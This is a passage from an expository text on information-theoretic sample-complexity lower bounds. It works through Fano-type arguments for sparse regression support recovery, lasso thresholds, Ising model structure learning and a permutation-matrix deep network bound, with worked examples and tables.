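where the inputs x_j are independent standard normal variables and the noise w is normal with variance σ². The observer knows k, β and σ² and sees the inputs and output of every example. Only S is unknown, so the hypotheses are the sets of k inputs out of p. For p = 1,000 and k = 10 there are about 2.6 · 10^23 such sets, and the log-cardinality is 53.9 nats.

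### Counting every set

For given input values, the information that an output y carries about S is the entropy of y minus the entropy of the noise. Both entropies use probability densities instead of probabilities because y and the noise are real-valued. Let v be the variance of y over the random choice of S and the noise. As with the binary neuron's noisy sum, a normal distribution has the largest entropy of any distribution with variance v, so the information is at most ½ log(v/σ²).

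Averaged over the inputs, v equals σ² + kβ²(1 − k/p). The factor 1 − k/p appears because the observer knows the inputs and can predict part of the sum without knowing S. If all p inputs were relevant, there would be nothing to learn. The logarithm is concave, so averaging v before taking the logarithm can only raise the bound. Dropping the factor 1 − k/p raises it slightly more, and each example carries at most ½ log(1 + kβ²/σ²) nats. Ignoring the small additive term in Fano's inequality, reliable recovery needs

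n ≥ log(p choose k) / (½ log(1 + kβ²/σ²)).

Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008) prove this bound in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*, keeping the factor 1 − k/p. Their proof works for any independent inputs with mean zero and variance one, such as random signs, not just Gaussian inputs.

### Revealing all but one input

Now suppose that someone tells the observer k − 1 of the relevant inputs. The observer can subtract their contribution from every output, which leaves βx_j + w for a single unknown input j. There are p − k + 1 possibilities for j, and by the same entropy argument each example carries at most ½ log(1 + β²/σ²) nats about it. Hence

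n ≥ log(p − k + 1) / (½ log(1 + β²/σ²)).

This is also a lower bound for the original problem. Extra information cannot make the best estimator worse, since an estimator can ignore it, so a sample too small for the easier problem is also too small for the original one. The sample size must therefore be at least the larger of the two bounds.

With p = 1,000, k = 10 and σ² = 1, the two arguments give the following.

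| | All sets of 10 inputs | Last input only |
|---|---|---|
| Log-cardinality (nats) | 53.9 | 6.90 |
| Nats per example, β² = 1 | 1.20 | 0.347 |
| Minimum examples, β² = 1 | 45 | 20 |
| Nats per example, β² = 0.01 | 0.0477 | 0.00498 |
| Minimum examples, β² = 0.01 | 1,130 | 1,390 |

The class of 10^23 hypotheses gives a higher bound than the class of 991 when the signal is strong, but a lower one when the signal is weak.

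### Why the smaller class can give the higher bound

A larger hypothesis class gives a stronger bound only if its log-cardinality grows by a larger factor than the information per example. Going from the small class to the large one multiplies the log-cardinality by 7.8 and the variance of the signal by ten. At β² = 1, the logarithm limits the increase in information per example to a factor of 3.5, so the bound goes up. At β² = 0.01, the logarithm is almost linear, so the information grows by a factor of 9.6 and the bound goes down. The two bounds cross at β² ≈ 0.071, where both require about 201 examples.

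The log-cardinality grows by less than a factor of ten because a set has no order. Choosing ten inputs one after another would take about 69 nats, but each set can be chosen in 10! orders, which removes 15 nats. If k stays fixed while p grows, this loss eventually becomes negligible and the large class gives the higher bound at any signal strength. With k = 10 and β² = 0.01, the large class gives the higher bound only once there are about 4 · 10^15 candidate inputs.

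The two classes also contain different kinds of mistake. Two random sets of ten inputs out of 1,000 share only 0.1 inputs on average, so most pairs of hypotheses in the large class differ almost completely, while any two in the small class differ in a single relevant input. Wang and colleagues describe the large class as measuring the effect of many distant competitors and the small class the effect of a few very close ones.

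Revealing inputs matters even more when the weights are unequal. Suppose nine relevant inputs have weight 100 and the tenth has weight 0.1. The total signal variance is about 90,000, and dividing 53.9 nats by the maximum information per example at that signal strength gives a minimum of about 10 examples. Revealing the nine large weights shows that exact recovery still needs about 1,390 examples. For this reason, Wang and colleagues state their results in terms of the smallest nonzero weight rather than the total signal strength.

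The bound also depends on the distribution of the inputs. Suppose each input is zero with probability 0.999, and the remaining values are scaled up so that the variance is still 1. In about 99 percent of examples, every relevant input is then zero and the output is only noise. For β² = 1, the bounds that Wang and colleagues derive for this case raise the minimum from 45 examples to about 600. Sparse inputs reduce storage and computation, and they require few additional examples as long as a typical example still has many nonzero relevant inputs.

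### What exhaustive search achieves

*Exhaustive search* fits a least-squares regression to every set of k inputs and picks the set with the smallest remaining error. Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, gives a sample size at which this succeeds. Let σ² = 1 and let β be the smallest nonzero weight in absolute value. For some constant C, the probability of error goes to zero when

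n > C · max{k log(p/k), log(p − k)/β²},

provided that (n − k)β² goes to infinity.

The proof groups the wrong sets by j, the number of relevant inputs they miss, and adds up their chances of fitting the data better than the true set. With p = 1,000 and k = 10, only 9,900 sets miss exactly one relevant input, while about 90 percent of all sets miss all ten. Sets that miss many inputs fit badly, but they are numerous and produce the term k log(p/k). The term log(p − k)/β² comes from the smaller number of sets that miss only a few inputs and fit almost as well as the true set. The same two kinds of wrong set that appear in the lower bounds therefore also limit exhaustive search.

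Wainwright's necessary condition is that n must be at least on the order of log(p/k)/β². It comes from applying Fano's inequality to the large class and bounding the information by the average pairwise KL divergence, which is kβ²(1 − k/p) nats per example. For a weak signal this is only about twice the entropy bound used above, but for a strong signal it is much too large. In the worked case with β² = 1, it is 9.9 nats per example instead of 1.2, so the lower bound on n falls from 45 examples to about 5.

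Wang and colleagues replaced the divergence with the entropy bound, added the revealed-inputs argument, and compared the result with Wainwright's sufficient condition. Their comparison covers weights of three sizes and omits constant factors from every sample size.

| Number of relevant inputs | β² | Necessary n | Sufficient n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to p | 1/k | p log p | p log p |
| Proportional to p | (log k)/k | p | p |
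| Proportional to p | Constant | p | p |
| Vanishing fraction of p | 1/k | k log(p − k) | k log(p − k) |
| Vanishing fraction of p | (log k)/k | Larger of k log(p/k)/log log k and k log(p − k)/log k | k log(p/k) |
| Vanishing fraction of p | Constant | Larger of k log(p/k)/log k and k | k log(p/k) |

The conditions agree up to a constant in the first four rows. In the last two, where relevant inputs are rare and their combined signal grows, they differ by at most a logarithmic factor. The necessary sample sizes also account for a separate requirement of at least k − 1 examples, which applies because the observer in this comparison does not know the weights' values.

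One consequence is that when a fixed fraction of the p inputs is relevant and the number of examples is proportional to p, exact recovery is possible only if β² is at least of order (log k)/k. With smaller weights, the number of examples must grow faster than p.

### The threshold for the lasso

Exhaustive search is hopeless in practice, since even the small example would require 10^23 regressions. The *lasso* is an efficient alternative. It chooses weights that minimize the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values, which drives many weights to exactly zero. Wainwright (2009), in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery Using ℓ1-Constrained Quadratic Programming*, found that for independent Gaussian inputs the lasso changes from failure to success at about

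n = 2k log(p − k).

The probability that it finds the right inputs with the right signs goes to zero with fewer examples, whatever the size of the penalty, and goes to one with more, if the penalty is suitable and the relevant weights are large enough.

To prove this, Wainwright first solves the lasso using only the relevant inputs and then checks whether any irrelevant input would enter the solution. The check computes one number for each irrelevant input, and none of them enter if all of these numbers lie between −1 and 1. Because the penalty shrinks the k relevant weights, part of their signal remains unexplained, and irrelevant inputs correlate with it by chance. This gives each number a variance of about k/n. The largest of p − k normal variables with that variance is about √(2(k/n) log(p − k)), which is below 1 when n exceeds 2k log(p − k).

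Wainwright also tested the prediction on simulated data, with 200 trials for each sample size. The success curves for three values of p were far apart when plotted against n, but coincided once n was rescaled by the predicted threshold.

For p = 1,000 and k = 10, the formula gives about 138 examples. At β² = 1, this is about three times the Fano bound of 45. At β² = 0.01, the Fano bound is 1,390, so the lasso cannot succeed with 138 examples. The two results are consistent because Wainwright's guarantee of success requires kβ² to grow, however slowly, and here it is only 0.1.

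When kβ² is roughly constant, k log(p − k) examples are necessary up to a constant factor, so the lasso is close to optimal for weights just large enough for its guarantee to apply. But when the signal is strong and a fixed fraction of the inputs is relevant, exhaustive search needs a number of examples proportional to p, while the lasso needs on the order of p log p. Stronger weights do not remove this gap, because the lasso's threshold does not depend on β.

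### Exact constants

Later work replaced the unspecified constants with exact ones. *Support Recovery of Sparse Signals* (2010) showed that when k is fixed, the required sample size is log p divided by a constant that depends on the signal and the noise. Scarlett and Cevher (2015), in *Limits on Support Recovery with Probabilistic Models*, covered cases in which k grows. Their lower bound reveals all but ℓ of the relevant inputs and then takes the best choice of ℓ. For equal weights it reads

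n ≥ max over ℓ from 1 to k of log(p − k + ℓ choose ℓ) / (½ log(1 + ℓβ²/σ²)).

Setting ℓ = k gives the large class, and ℓ = 1 gives the small one. In the worked example, the largest value occurs at ℓ = k when β² = 1 and at ℓ = 1 when β² = 0.01, so the intermediate classes do not increase it. Scarlett and Cevher also prove a sufficient condition of almost the same form. For several scalings of k and the weights with p, the two conditions agree to leading order, including the constant.

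Their lower bound, unlike Fano's inequality, gives a strong converse, meaning that the error probability tends to 1 below the threshold. The proof studies how the information in the particular sample varies around its average, whereas Fano's inequality uses only the average.

Scarlett and Cevher also examined what happens when the observer sees only the sign of each noisy output. With few relevant inputs and a weak signal, the required number of examples rises by a factor of only π/2, or about 1.57, because noise already hides most of the output's value. With a strong signal and k proportional to p, the output is more precise, so keeping only its sign loses more information, and the requirement rises from the order of p to at least the order of p√(log p).

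### All or nothing

These results concern exact recovery, but someone might be satisfied with finding half of the relevant inputs. Versions of Fano's argument that allow errors show that with a fraction 1 − ε of the threshold sample size, an estimator can find at most about a fraction 1 − ε of the relevant inputs. This bound does not rule out finding half the inputs with half the threshold sample size.

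Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, proved that this hope is false in one important regime. They set β = 1 and consider the sample size

n* = 2k log(p/k) / log(1 + k/σ²).

This is the bound for the large class, with log(p choose k) replaced by its leading term k log(p/k). With slightly more than n* examples, the maximum-likelihood estimator, which picks the set of inputs that best explains the data, finds almost all the relevant inputs. With slightly fewer, no estimator finds any fixed fraction of them, and no test does better than guessing at whether the outputs depend on the inputs.

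The success half of the theorem requires k to be a vanishing fraction of p, and the failure half requires k to be at most p^(1/2−δ) for some fixed δ > 0. Both halves require k/σ² to exceed a constant that depends on how close n is to n*. Success means finding almost all the inputs, so the difficulty of identifying the last one does not affect the threshold.

The sudden jump follows from a limit on how much information each example can provide. The information in the next example is at most ½ log(1 + m/σ²), where m is the expected squared error of the observer's best estimate of the weights so far. Before any data arrive, m is about k. If n* examples suffice to find nearly all the inputs, they must together provide about log(p choose k) nats. That is n* times the most that a single example can provide, so almost every example must provide close to the maximum. This is possible only if m stays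 near k, so the observer learns almost nothing about the individual weights until the end. In the ordinary binary neuron, by contrast, later labels carry less information than earlier ones.

For p = 1,000, k = 10 and σ² = 1, n* is about 38. The Fano bound of 45 is higher because it uses the exact number of sets, and the ratio of the two values tends to 1 only slowly as p/k grows. The theorem applies in the limit of large p and does not guarantee a sharp jump at this size.

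The jump is also less extreme when a fixed fraction of the inputs is relevant. Reeves and colleagues cite earlier exact formulas for that case, which show that the error still drops suddenly if the signal is strong enough, but at a sample size strictly above n*. The observer has already learned something before the drop and still makes some errors after it. As the fraction of relevant inputs shrinks to zero, the formulas approach the all-or-nothing pattern.

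In 2019 the exact threshold was still open for k between √p and a vanishing fraction of p, and so was the case of weak signals. *It was "all" for "nothing"* (2021) covered every k that is a vanishing fraction of p, but for a related family of models with discrete, noiseless outputs. Its proof shows that in these models, a suitable success result above the threshold implies total failure below it.

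## Recovering the connections of an Ising model

Support recovery in sparse regression means finding the inputs that influence a single output. In an *Ising model*, p binary units influence one another through weighted connections. The observer sees the value of every unit and has to find out which pairs are directly connected. The model comes from physics, where it describes magnets. In machine learning, it is known as a *Boltzmann machine* without hidden units.

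Each unit takes the value +1 or −1, and a configuration x = (x₁, …, x_p) has probability

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp(Σ θ_st x_s x_t), summed over all connected pairs s, t,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A positive weight θ_st makes units s and t more likely to agree, and a negative weight makes them more likely to disagree. Santhanam and Wainwright (2009), in *Information-theoretic limits of selecting binary graphical models in high dimensions*, mention voting records as an application. Each unit is a politician, each sample records the votes on one bill, and a positive weight means that two politicians tend to vote alike even when everyone else's votes are known.

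Two units can therefore be correlated without being connected. For example, if units 1 and 3 are both connected to unit 2 but not to each other, they are still correlated. The connected pairs are the edges of a graph, and the task is to recover this graph exactly from n independent configurations.

Unit i equals +1 with probability σ(2 Σ θ_ij x_j) given the values x_j of all the other units, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It behaves like a neuron with a noisy binary output, and its connections are its non-zero weights θ_ij. But its inputs are other units, so their distribution also depends on the unknown weights. Strong weights can make the inputs almost identical to one another, and then it is very hard to tell which ones are connected to unit i.

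### The divergence between two graphs

Suppose that every connection has the same weight λ > 0 and that the observer knows λ. Let G and H be two graphs with the same normalizing constant Z. In the logarithm of P_G/P_H, every edge that the graphs share cancels, so

D(P_G‖P_H) = λ · (sum of E_G[x_s x_t] over edges only in G − sum of E_G[x_s x_t] over edges only in H).

Here E_G[x_s x_t] is the average product of the two units under G, which equals their correlation. The divergence is small if G and H differ in few edges and, under G, the pairs connected only in H are almost as strongly correlated as the pairs connected only in G.

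A network of three units with two connections shows both effects. Let G have the edges 1–2 and 2–3, and let H have 1–2 and 1–3. Under G, connected units have correlation tanh λ, while units 1 and 3 have correlation tanh² λ. The divergence between G and H is therefore λ tanh λ (1 − tanh λ), which is 0.009 nats at λ = 0.1, about 0.18 at λ = 1, and 0.00045 at λ = 5. Weak connections are hard to detect because they barely affect the data. With strong connections, all three units nearly always agree, whichever two pairs are connected. In the limit of infinite λ, the three possible graphs produce the same distribution.

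### Three hypothesis classes

Santhanam and Wainwright consider all graphs in which no unit has more than d connections. They apply Fano's inequality to three hypothesis classes within this set.

One class contains every such graph, and it is useful because it is large. Dividing the units into d + 1 equal groups and matching the members of each pair of groups one to one, in every possible way, gives a log-cardinality of at least (dp/4) log(p/(8d)). A configuration of p binary units carries at most p bits, so the observer needs at least about (d/8) log(p/(8d)) samples. This bound does not depend on the weight λ, so it stays the same even if the connections are too weak to notice.

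The second class is for weak connections. It contains the M = p(p − 1)/2 graphs with exactly one edge, and its bound has a short derivation:

1. If the edge joins s and t, then P(x) = exp(λ x_s x_t)/(2^p cosh λ). The two units have correlation (e^λ − e^(−λ))/(e^λ + e^(−λ)) = tanh λ, and every other pair is uncorrelated.
2. All M graphs have the same Z, so the divergence formula applies. For any two of them, it gives D = λ(tanh λ − 0) = λ tanh λ.
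3. The average pairwise divergence bounds the information in one sample, so n samples carry at most nλ tanh λ nats about the graph.
4. By Fano's inequality, an error probability of at most 1/2 requires n ≥ (½ log M − log 2)/(λ tanh λ).

For large p the numerator is close to log p. Santhanam and Wainwright state the bound as log p/(2λ tanh λ), which is weaker by a factor of two. When λ is small, tanh λ is close to λ, so halving the weight quadruples the required sample size.

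The third class is for strong connections. It starts from a graph in which the units form separate groups of d + 1, and every unit has a connection to all the others in its group. Such a fully connected group is a *clique*. Deleting a single edge in one of the cliques gives a hypothesis, and there are at least pd/4 ways to do this. If G lacks the edge s–t and H lacks u–v, the divergence is

D(P_G‖P_H) = λ · (E_G[x_u x_v] − E_G[x_s x_t]).

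Units s and t are not directly connected under G, but they share d − 1 neighbors. Santhanam and Wainwright prove that the correlation between s and t approaches 1 exponentially fast as λd grows. Both correlations in the formula are then close to 1, so the divergence is close to zero.

When d = 10 and λ = 1, the other nine units of the clique almost always agree, and each pulls s and t toward their common value. As a result, s and t disagree in about one sample in 33 million without the edge s–t, and about one in 240 million with it. Detecting the edge requires seeing such disagreements, because in nearly all samples the whole clique has the same sign, with positive and negative equally likely.

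### The combined condition

Each class lies within the full set of graphs with at most d connections per unit, so the sample size must exceed the largest of the three bounds. For an error probability below 1/2, n must be greater than

max { log p/(2λ tanh λ), e^(λd) log(pd/4 − 1)/(4λd e^λ), (d/8) log(p/(8d)) }.

The clique term in the 2009 version grows only as e^(λd/4). The form given here is from their 2012 journal article, as Vuffray, Misra and colleagues (2016) quote it in *Interaction Screening*. Yang and Honorio's proof for deep networks also uses a restricted class.

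For p = 1,000 units and d = 10, the three terms are as follows.

| Hypothesis class | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single edges | 347 | 15 | 5 |
| Cliques missing one edge | 5 | 35 | 1,585 |
| All graphs with at most 10 connections per unit | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The single-edge class gives the highest bound up to λ ≈ 0.42, and the cliques give it for stronger connections. As in sparse regression, the largest class does not always give the highest bound. Here the class of all graphs never does, because its bound on the information per sample is a full bit for every unit.

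The first two terms could also be made much stronger using the same classes. For single edges, comparing each graph with the empty graph instead of with the other graphs lowers the divergence to λ tanh λ − log cosh λ, which is about half as large for weak connections and never exceeds one bit. The minimum sample sizes become 1,180, 53 and 18 at λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. For the cliques, computing the correlations exactly by summing over the possible values of the other nine units raises the minimum to about 390, 22,800 and 68 million at the same values of λ. For strong connections, this minimum grows roughly like e^(2λ(d−1)), while the published term has an exponent of only λd.

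The required number of samples grows exponentially with d unless λ shrinks at least as fast as 1/d. If λ does shrink that fast, the single-edge bound is at least of order d² log p. Santhanam and Wainwright conclude that in the worst case every method needs on the order of max{d², 1/λ²} · log p samples, whatever the weight.

They also study graphs with at most k edges in total, for which the corresponding requirement is max{k, 1/λ²} · log p. The hard graphs in the proof contain a clique of about √k units. A graph with 1,000 units and ten connections each has k = 5,000 edges, so the clique would have about 70 units, too many to fit in a graph with at most ten connections per unit. The result therefore does not show that such a graph needs on the order of 5,000 log p samples.

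### General recipes for choosing the class

A new restriction on the graphs normally requires a new hypothesis class and a new bound on the divergence. Shanmugam, Tandon and colleagues (2014), in *On the Information Theoretic Limits of Learning Ising Models*, reduce this work to looking for one of two structures. For both, they start with a base graph that satisfies the restriction and delete a single edge to obtain each hypothesis. The Ising model on the base graph is then the reference distribution for the whole class.

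If any edge may be deleted, the divergence from the base graph is at most λ tanh λ, which gives a useful bound for weak connections. For strong connections, the recipe deletes only edges whose endpoints remain linked by many short paths. Suppose that m paths of at most ℓ steps link two units and share no other units. The correlation between the two is then at least

1 − 2/(1 + R^m), where R = (1 + tanh^ℓ λ)/(1 − tanh^ℓ λ).

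With λ = 1, five two-step paths are enough to keep the correlation above 0.997 without a direct connection. A clique has many such paths, but the recipe also works where cliques are impossible, for example in graphs without short cycles. It still gives a lower bound of order d² log p when every unit must have either d or d − 1 connections, so a much smaller set of graphs can be just as hard.

Shanmugam and colleagues extend the argument from worst-case graphs to random ones. Each possible edge is present independently with probability c/p, where c grows faster than p^(3/4). Two units then have about c²/p neighbors in common, so most pairs have many two-step paths between them. The proof applies Fano's inequality to graphs with a typical number of edges. It uses a covering in which the reference for each graph omits the edges between pairs with many two-step paths. Once λ is at least of order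 √p/c, the required sample size grows at least like cosh(2λ)^(c²/(6p)), apart from smaller factors. The bound concerns the average error, so it shows that typical dense graphs are hard to learn when connections are strong.

### What algorithms achieve

If the graph has no cycles, Chow and Liu's 1968 method efficiently finds the maximum-likelihood graph. In general, finding it requires an impractically slow search over all permitted graphs. Santhanam and Wainwright analyze this search for known weights. When λ is of order 1/d, the search succeeds with on the order of d³ log p samples, a factor of d above their lower bound.

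Bresler, Mossel and Sly found a method that runs in time polynomial in p, but the exponent grows with d. *Efficiently learning Ising models on arbitrary graphs* (Bresler, 2014) gives a greedy algorithm whose exponent does not grow with d. It relies on the fact that neighboring units always share a minimum amount of information. According to Vuffray and colleagues, the algorithm runs in time roughly proportional to p² and needs only on the order of log p samples, but the number of samples grows doubly exponentially with the maximum degree and the largest weight. The lower bound on the number of samples is only singly exponential.

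Vuffray and colleagues closed this part of the gap with *interaction screening*. For each unit u, their method looks for weights θ_ui that minimize

(1/n) Σ exp(−Σ θ_ui x_u x_i), with the outer sum over samples and the inner sum over the other units,

plus a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, as in the lasso. At the true weights, the exponential cancels every factor in P(x) that involves x_u. In the reweighted average, unit u then looks uncorrelated with all the others, so the true weights minimize the expected value of the unpenalized objective. The objective is convex, which makes the minimum easy to find. A final step sets small estimated weights to zero.

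*Learning Graphical Models Using Multiplicative Weights* (Klivans and Meka, 2017) treats each unit as a neuron. To find the connections of unit i, its algorithm, the *Sparsitron*, gives every other unit two equal initial scores, one for a positive connection and one for a negative connection. After each sample, it predicts unit i from the current scores and multiplies each score by a factor that depends on how much that possible connection contributed to the error. The scores of units without a connection to i soon become negligible.

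A model can predict well with the wrong weights, because if two inputs always agree, shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the predictions. Klivans and Meka rule out this case by showing that, when all weights equal λ and no unit has a bias, each unit takes each of its two values with probability at least ½e^(−2λd), whatever the values of the others. Inputs therefore disagree often enough to separate their weights, but the number of samples needed is exponential in λd.

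The table compares the results when all weights equal λ. Every sample size also contains a factor of order log p, and it omits other powers of d.

| Result | Growth for strong connections | Growth for weak connections |
|---|---|---|
| Published lower bound | e^(λd) | 1/λ² |
| Exhaustive search, known weights | e^(2λd) | 1/λ² |
| Exhaustive search, unknown weights | e^(4λd) | 1/λ⁴ |
| Interaction screening | e^(6λd) | 1/λ² |
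| Sparsitron | e^(Cλd) for some constant C | 1/λ⁴ |

Efficient algorithms match the lower bound in their logarithmic dependence on p and, with interaction screening, in their 1/λ² dependence when connections are weak. They also confirm that a single exponential in λd is enough, but the best possible exponent for efficient methods is still unknown. With exact correlations, the clique class gives a lower bound with exponent 2λ(d − 1), which nearly equals the exponent for exhaustive search with known weights. Interaction screening has an exponent three times as large. At λd = 5, e^(6λd) is almost 500 million times e^(2λd).

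The dependence on degree is not settled either. When λ = 1/d, the guarantee for interaction screening is of order d⁵ log p, while the lower bound is of order d² log p. The guarantee also has very large constants. For p = 1,000, d = 10 and λ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 3 · 10^14 samples to guarantee an error probability of 1/2, while the lower bound from the single-edge class is only 1,180. The theorem gives a sufficient condition from a general proof, so the method may work with far fewer samples.

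Klivans and Meka extend the Sparsitron to models in which up to t units interact jointly. The sample size still grows only logarithmically with p, but the running time grows like p raised to a power proportional to t. They give evidence that this running time is close to the best possible, since a much faster method would also solve the notoriously hard problem of finding t relevant bits from noisy observations of whether their sum is odd or even.

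## A deep network built from permutation matrices

The unknown in a deep network is a stack of real-valued matrices, rather than a graph as in an Ising model, so applying Fano's inequality requires choosing a finite class of such stacks. Yang and Honorio chose layers that do little more than reorder their inputs. For a network with p inputs and d hidden layers, each of which reorders r coordinates, they found that exact recovery takes at least on the order of dr log r + p examples.

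They believed this to be the first information-theoretic lower bound for deep networks, but it is at most the first for fully-connected ones. Du and colleagues proved a minimax lower bound for convolutional networks with linear activations in 2018, which Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024) cite in *How many samples are needed to train a deep neural network?*

The result also changed between drafts. The first version, *Information Theoretic Sample Complexity Lower Bound for Feed-Forward Fully-Connected Deep Networks* (2020), gave a bound of order log r + p/(rd), which decreases with depth. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 4 for p = 100, r = 50 and d = 10, while dr log r + p is about 2,060.

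### Drawing the label first

A classifier normally receives an input x and computes a label y from it. Yang and Honorio reverse the order, so that the label comes first and the network produces the input:

1. Draw a label y, which is +1 or −1.
2. Multiply it by a vector u of p numbers to get h₀ = y·u.
3. For each layer k from 1 to d, compute h_k = W_k h_(k−1) + ε_k. Here W_k is a p × p matrix, and ε_k is fresh Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate.
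4. Output x = h_d.

The observer sees n independent pairs (x, y) and has to name the vector u and all d matrices. There are no nonlinear activations anywhere, which is what makes the calculation possible. Given the label, x is a sum of normal variables and therefore normal itself. Its mean is yμ, where

μ = W_d ⋯ W₂ W₁ u.

### The hypothesis class

Every matrix in the class treats the first r coordinates differently from the other p − r. It rearranges the first r in some order and multiplies each of the others by

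c = 1/(p − r + 1).

With p = 100 and r = 50, c is 1/51. After ten layers, a signal in one of the last 50 coordinates shrinks to about 10^(−17) of its original size. Yang and Honorio describe r as reflecting the rank of the matrices. The rank is actually p, because c is not zero, but only r directions pass through a layer at full strength. Setting c to zero would erase the other coordinates, so the output would not depend on their entries in u.

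The entries of u have fixed magnitudes that fall geometrically, and each can be positive or negative. The geometric decrease keeps the length of u at 1 or less however many entries there are. For example, squared magnitudes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1. The decrease also makes all the magnitudes different, so rearranging the entries always changes the vector.

A tiny network shows how the pieces fit together. Let p = 3, r = 2 and d = 2, so that c = 1/2, and use the squared magnitudes just mentioned. The entries of u are then ±0.71, ±0.50 and ±0.35. Suppose the signs are plus, minus, plus, the first layer swaps the first two coordinates, and the second layer leaves them in place. For y = +1, and leaving out the noise, the signal changes as follows:

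(0.71, −0.50, 0.35) → (−0.50, 0.71, 0.18) → (−0.50, 0.71, 0.09).

Each layer either swaps or doesn't, and there are eight choices of signs, so there are 2 · 2 · 8 = 32 hypotheses. Some of these produce the same data because two swaps cancel, but Fano's inequality still holds.

In general each layer has r! possible orders and u has 2^p possible sign patterns. The class contains

M = (r!)^d · 2^p

hypotheses, and its log-cardinality is d log r! + p log 2. Since log r! is roughly r log r − r, this is of order dr log r + p. The bound has the same form because the information per example turns out not to depend on p, r or d at all.

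### Why every hypothesis has the same covariance

The KL divergence between two normal distributions has a simple formula when they have the same covariance matrix. Using permutation matrices avoids the additional terms that appear otherwise, which involve determinants and inverse matrices and can grow with the number of coordinates.

The noise that enters at layer k passes through all the later layers before it reaches x. Its variance stays σ² in each of the first r coordinates, because the layers only permute these coordinates, and permuting independent, identically distributed noise doesn't change its distribution. In the other coordinates, each later layer multiplies the variance by c², whatever the hypothesis. In matrix form, W_k W_kᵀ is always the same diagonal matrix, with r entries equal to 1 and p − r entries equal to c².

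Adding up the noise from all d layers gives x a variance of dσ² in each of the first r coordinates, and of

σ²(1 + c² + c⁴ + … + c^(2(d−1)))

in each of the others. Different coordinates have independent noise. Neither the permutations nor the signs appear in these formulas, so all M hypotheses have the same covariance matrix, Σ. In the tiny network Σ is diagonal with entries 2σ², 2σ² and 1.25σ², whether or not either layer swaps.

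Two hypotheses can therefore differ only in the mean of x. If their means for y = +1 are μ and μ′, the divergence of one example is

D = ½ (μ − μ′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − μ′).

The last layer alone adds noise of variance σ² in every direction, so D is at most ‖μ − μ′‖²/(2σ²), where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. No layer lengthens a vector, and u has length at most 1. Both means then lie within distance 1 of the origin and within distance 2 of each other, which gives

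D ≤ 2²/(2σ²) = 2/σ².

The label itself adds nothing, because its distribution is the same under every hypothesis.

This upper limit includes only the noise from the last layer and assumes that the two means point in opposite directions, so most pairs of hypotheses are harder to tell apart than this limit implies. It still holds for every pair, and widening or deepening the network adds hypotheses without raising it. In the Ising classes, by contrast, the divergence depended on how the graph connected the units.

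### Applying Fano's inequality

With at most 2/σ² nats per example, Fano's inequality becomes

P(G ≠ V) ≥ 1 − (2n/σ² + log 2)/(d log r! + p log 2).

The right side is at least 1/2 whenever

n ≤ σ²(d log r! + p log 2 − log 4)/4.

With p = 100, r = 50, d = 10 and σ² = 1, one permutation of 50 coordinates contributes log 50! ≈ 148.5 nats, so ten layers contribute about 1,485 nats. The 100 signs add another 69, for a total of 1,554. Subtracting log 4 and dividing by four gives 388. With 388 or fewer examples, every estimator has at least a 50 percent chance of selecting the wrong network, averaged over the class. Reducing the error to 1 percent requires at least 769 examples.

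This network has ten 100 × 100 matrices and a vector of 100 numbers, or 100,100 weight entries in all. The bound is about one example for every 258 entries. It is so low because the observer knows the form of the class. For each matrix, the observer knows that almost all of the 10,000 entries are zero and is uncertain only about a single ordering of 50 items.

The table shows how the result changes with the size of the network, again with σ² = 1.

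| p | r | d | Weight entries | Log-cardinality (nats) | Largest n with error at least 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 10,100 | 218 | 54 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100,100 | 220 | 54 |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 100,100 | 1,554 | 388 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 100,100 | 3,707 | 926 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 1,000,100 | 14,917 | 3,728 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 10,001,000 | 26,806 | 6,701 |

Three of these networks have the same number of weights, but their bounds range from 54 to 926 depending on r. In the last row, p and r are ten times as large as in the third row, and the network has 100 times as many weights, but the bound is only 17 times as large.

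The bound is also proportional to the noise variance. At σ² = 4, learning the same ten-layer network requires more than 1,552 examples, while at σ² = 0.01 the bound is 3. As with the single neuron, each example carries more information when there is less noise.

### From permutations to networks in general

Yang and Honorio state their result for feed-forward, fully-connected networks in general. They rely on the subclass argument that a bound for a small class also holds for a larger class that contains it. By this argument, 388 examples would also be too few if the layers could be any matrices.

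That reasoning holds for any family that contains the permutation networks. Examples are the reversed process with arbitrary real matrices and a family that lets each layer choose its activation function from a set that includes the identity. The reasoning does not cover a family in which every unit must apply ReLU, because a ReLU sets negative values to zero and so destroys about half of the signs. Two ReLU units can together pass a number through unchanged, since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. A ReLU network of twice the width can therefore compute the same noiseless function. But the proof needs normal distributions with a common covariance, and noise that passes through ReLUs is no longer normal. As of 2024, Golestaneh and colleagues knew of no minimax lower bound that matched the upper bounds for deep feed-forward networks with nonlinear activations.

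Leaving out the activations also removes most of what depth normally contributes. A product of matrices is just another matrix, so x depends on all the layers only through the single vector μ. If the two labels are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the label once x is known:

P(y = +1 | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2μᵀΣ⁻¹x)).

This is one neuron with a noisy binary output, of the same form as a unit in the Ising model. Adding layers to the permutation network gives the observer more to identify, but x and y are still related through a single neuron, only with more noise. With ten layers and σ² = 1, the first 50 coordinates have noise of variance 10, while μ has length at most 1. Even someone who knew every weight exactly would mislabel more than 37 percent of inputs.

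The reversed order is the more serious restriction. Unlike in sparse regression, the weights here shape the inputs, so even an unlabeled x is informative, because it tends to lie on the side of μ or of −μ. The photographs in an image classifier's training set, by contrast, exist before anyone chooses the weights. A model with a fixed input distribution does not contain the reversed process as a special case, so the subclass argument does not extend the bound to such a model.

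For a class of this size, the usual order would have given a larger minimum sample size with less work. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit whatever the activation function, and the log-cardinality of 1,554 nats is 2,242 bits. By Fano's inequality, every estimator would therefore err with probability at least 1/2 for n up to 1,120.

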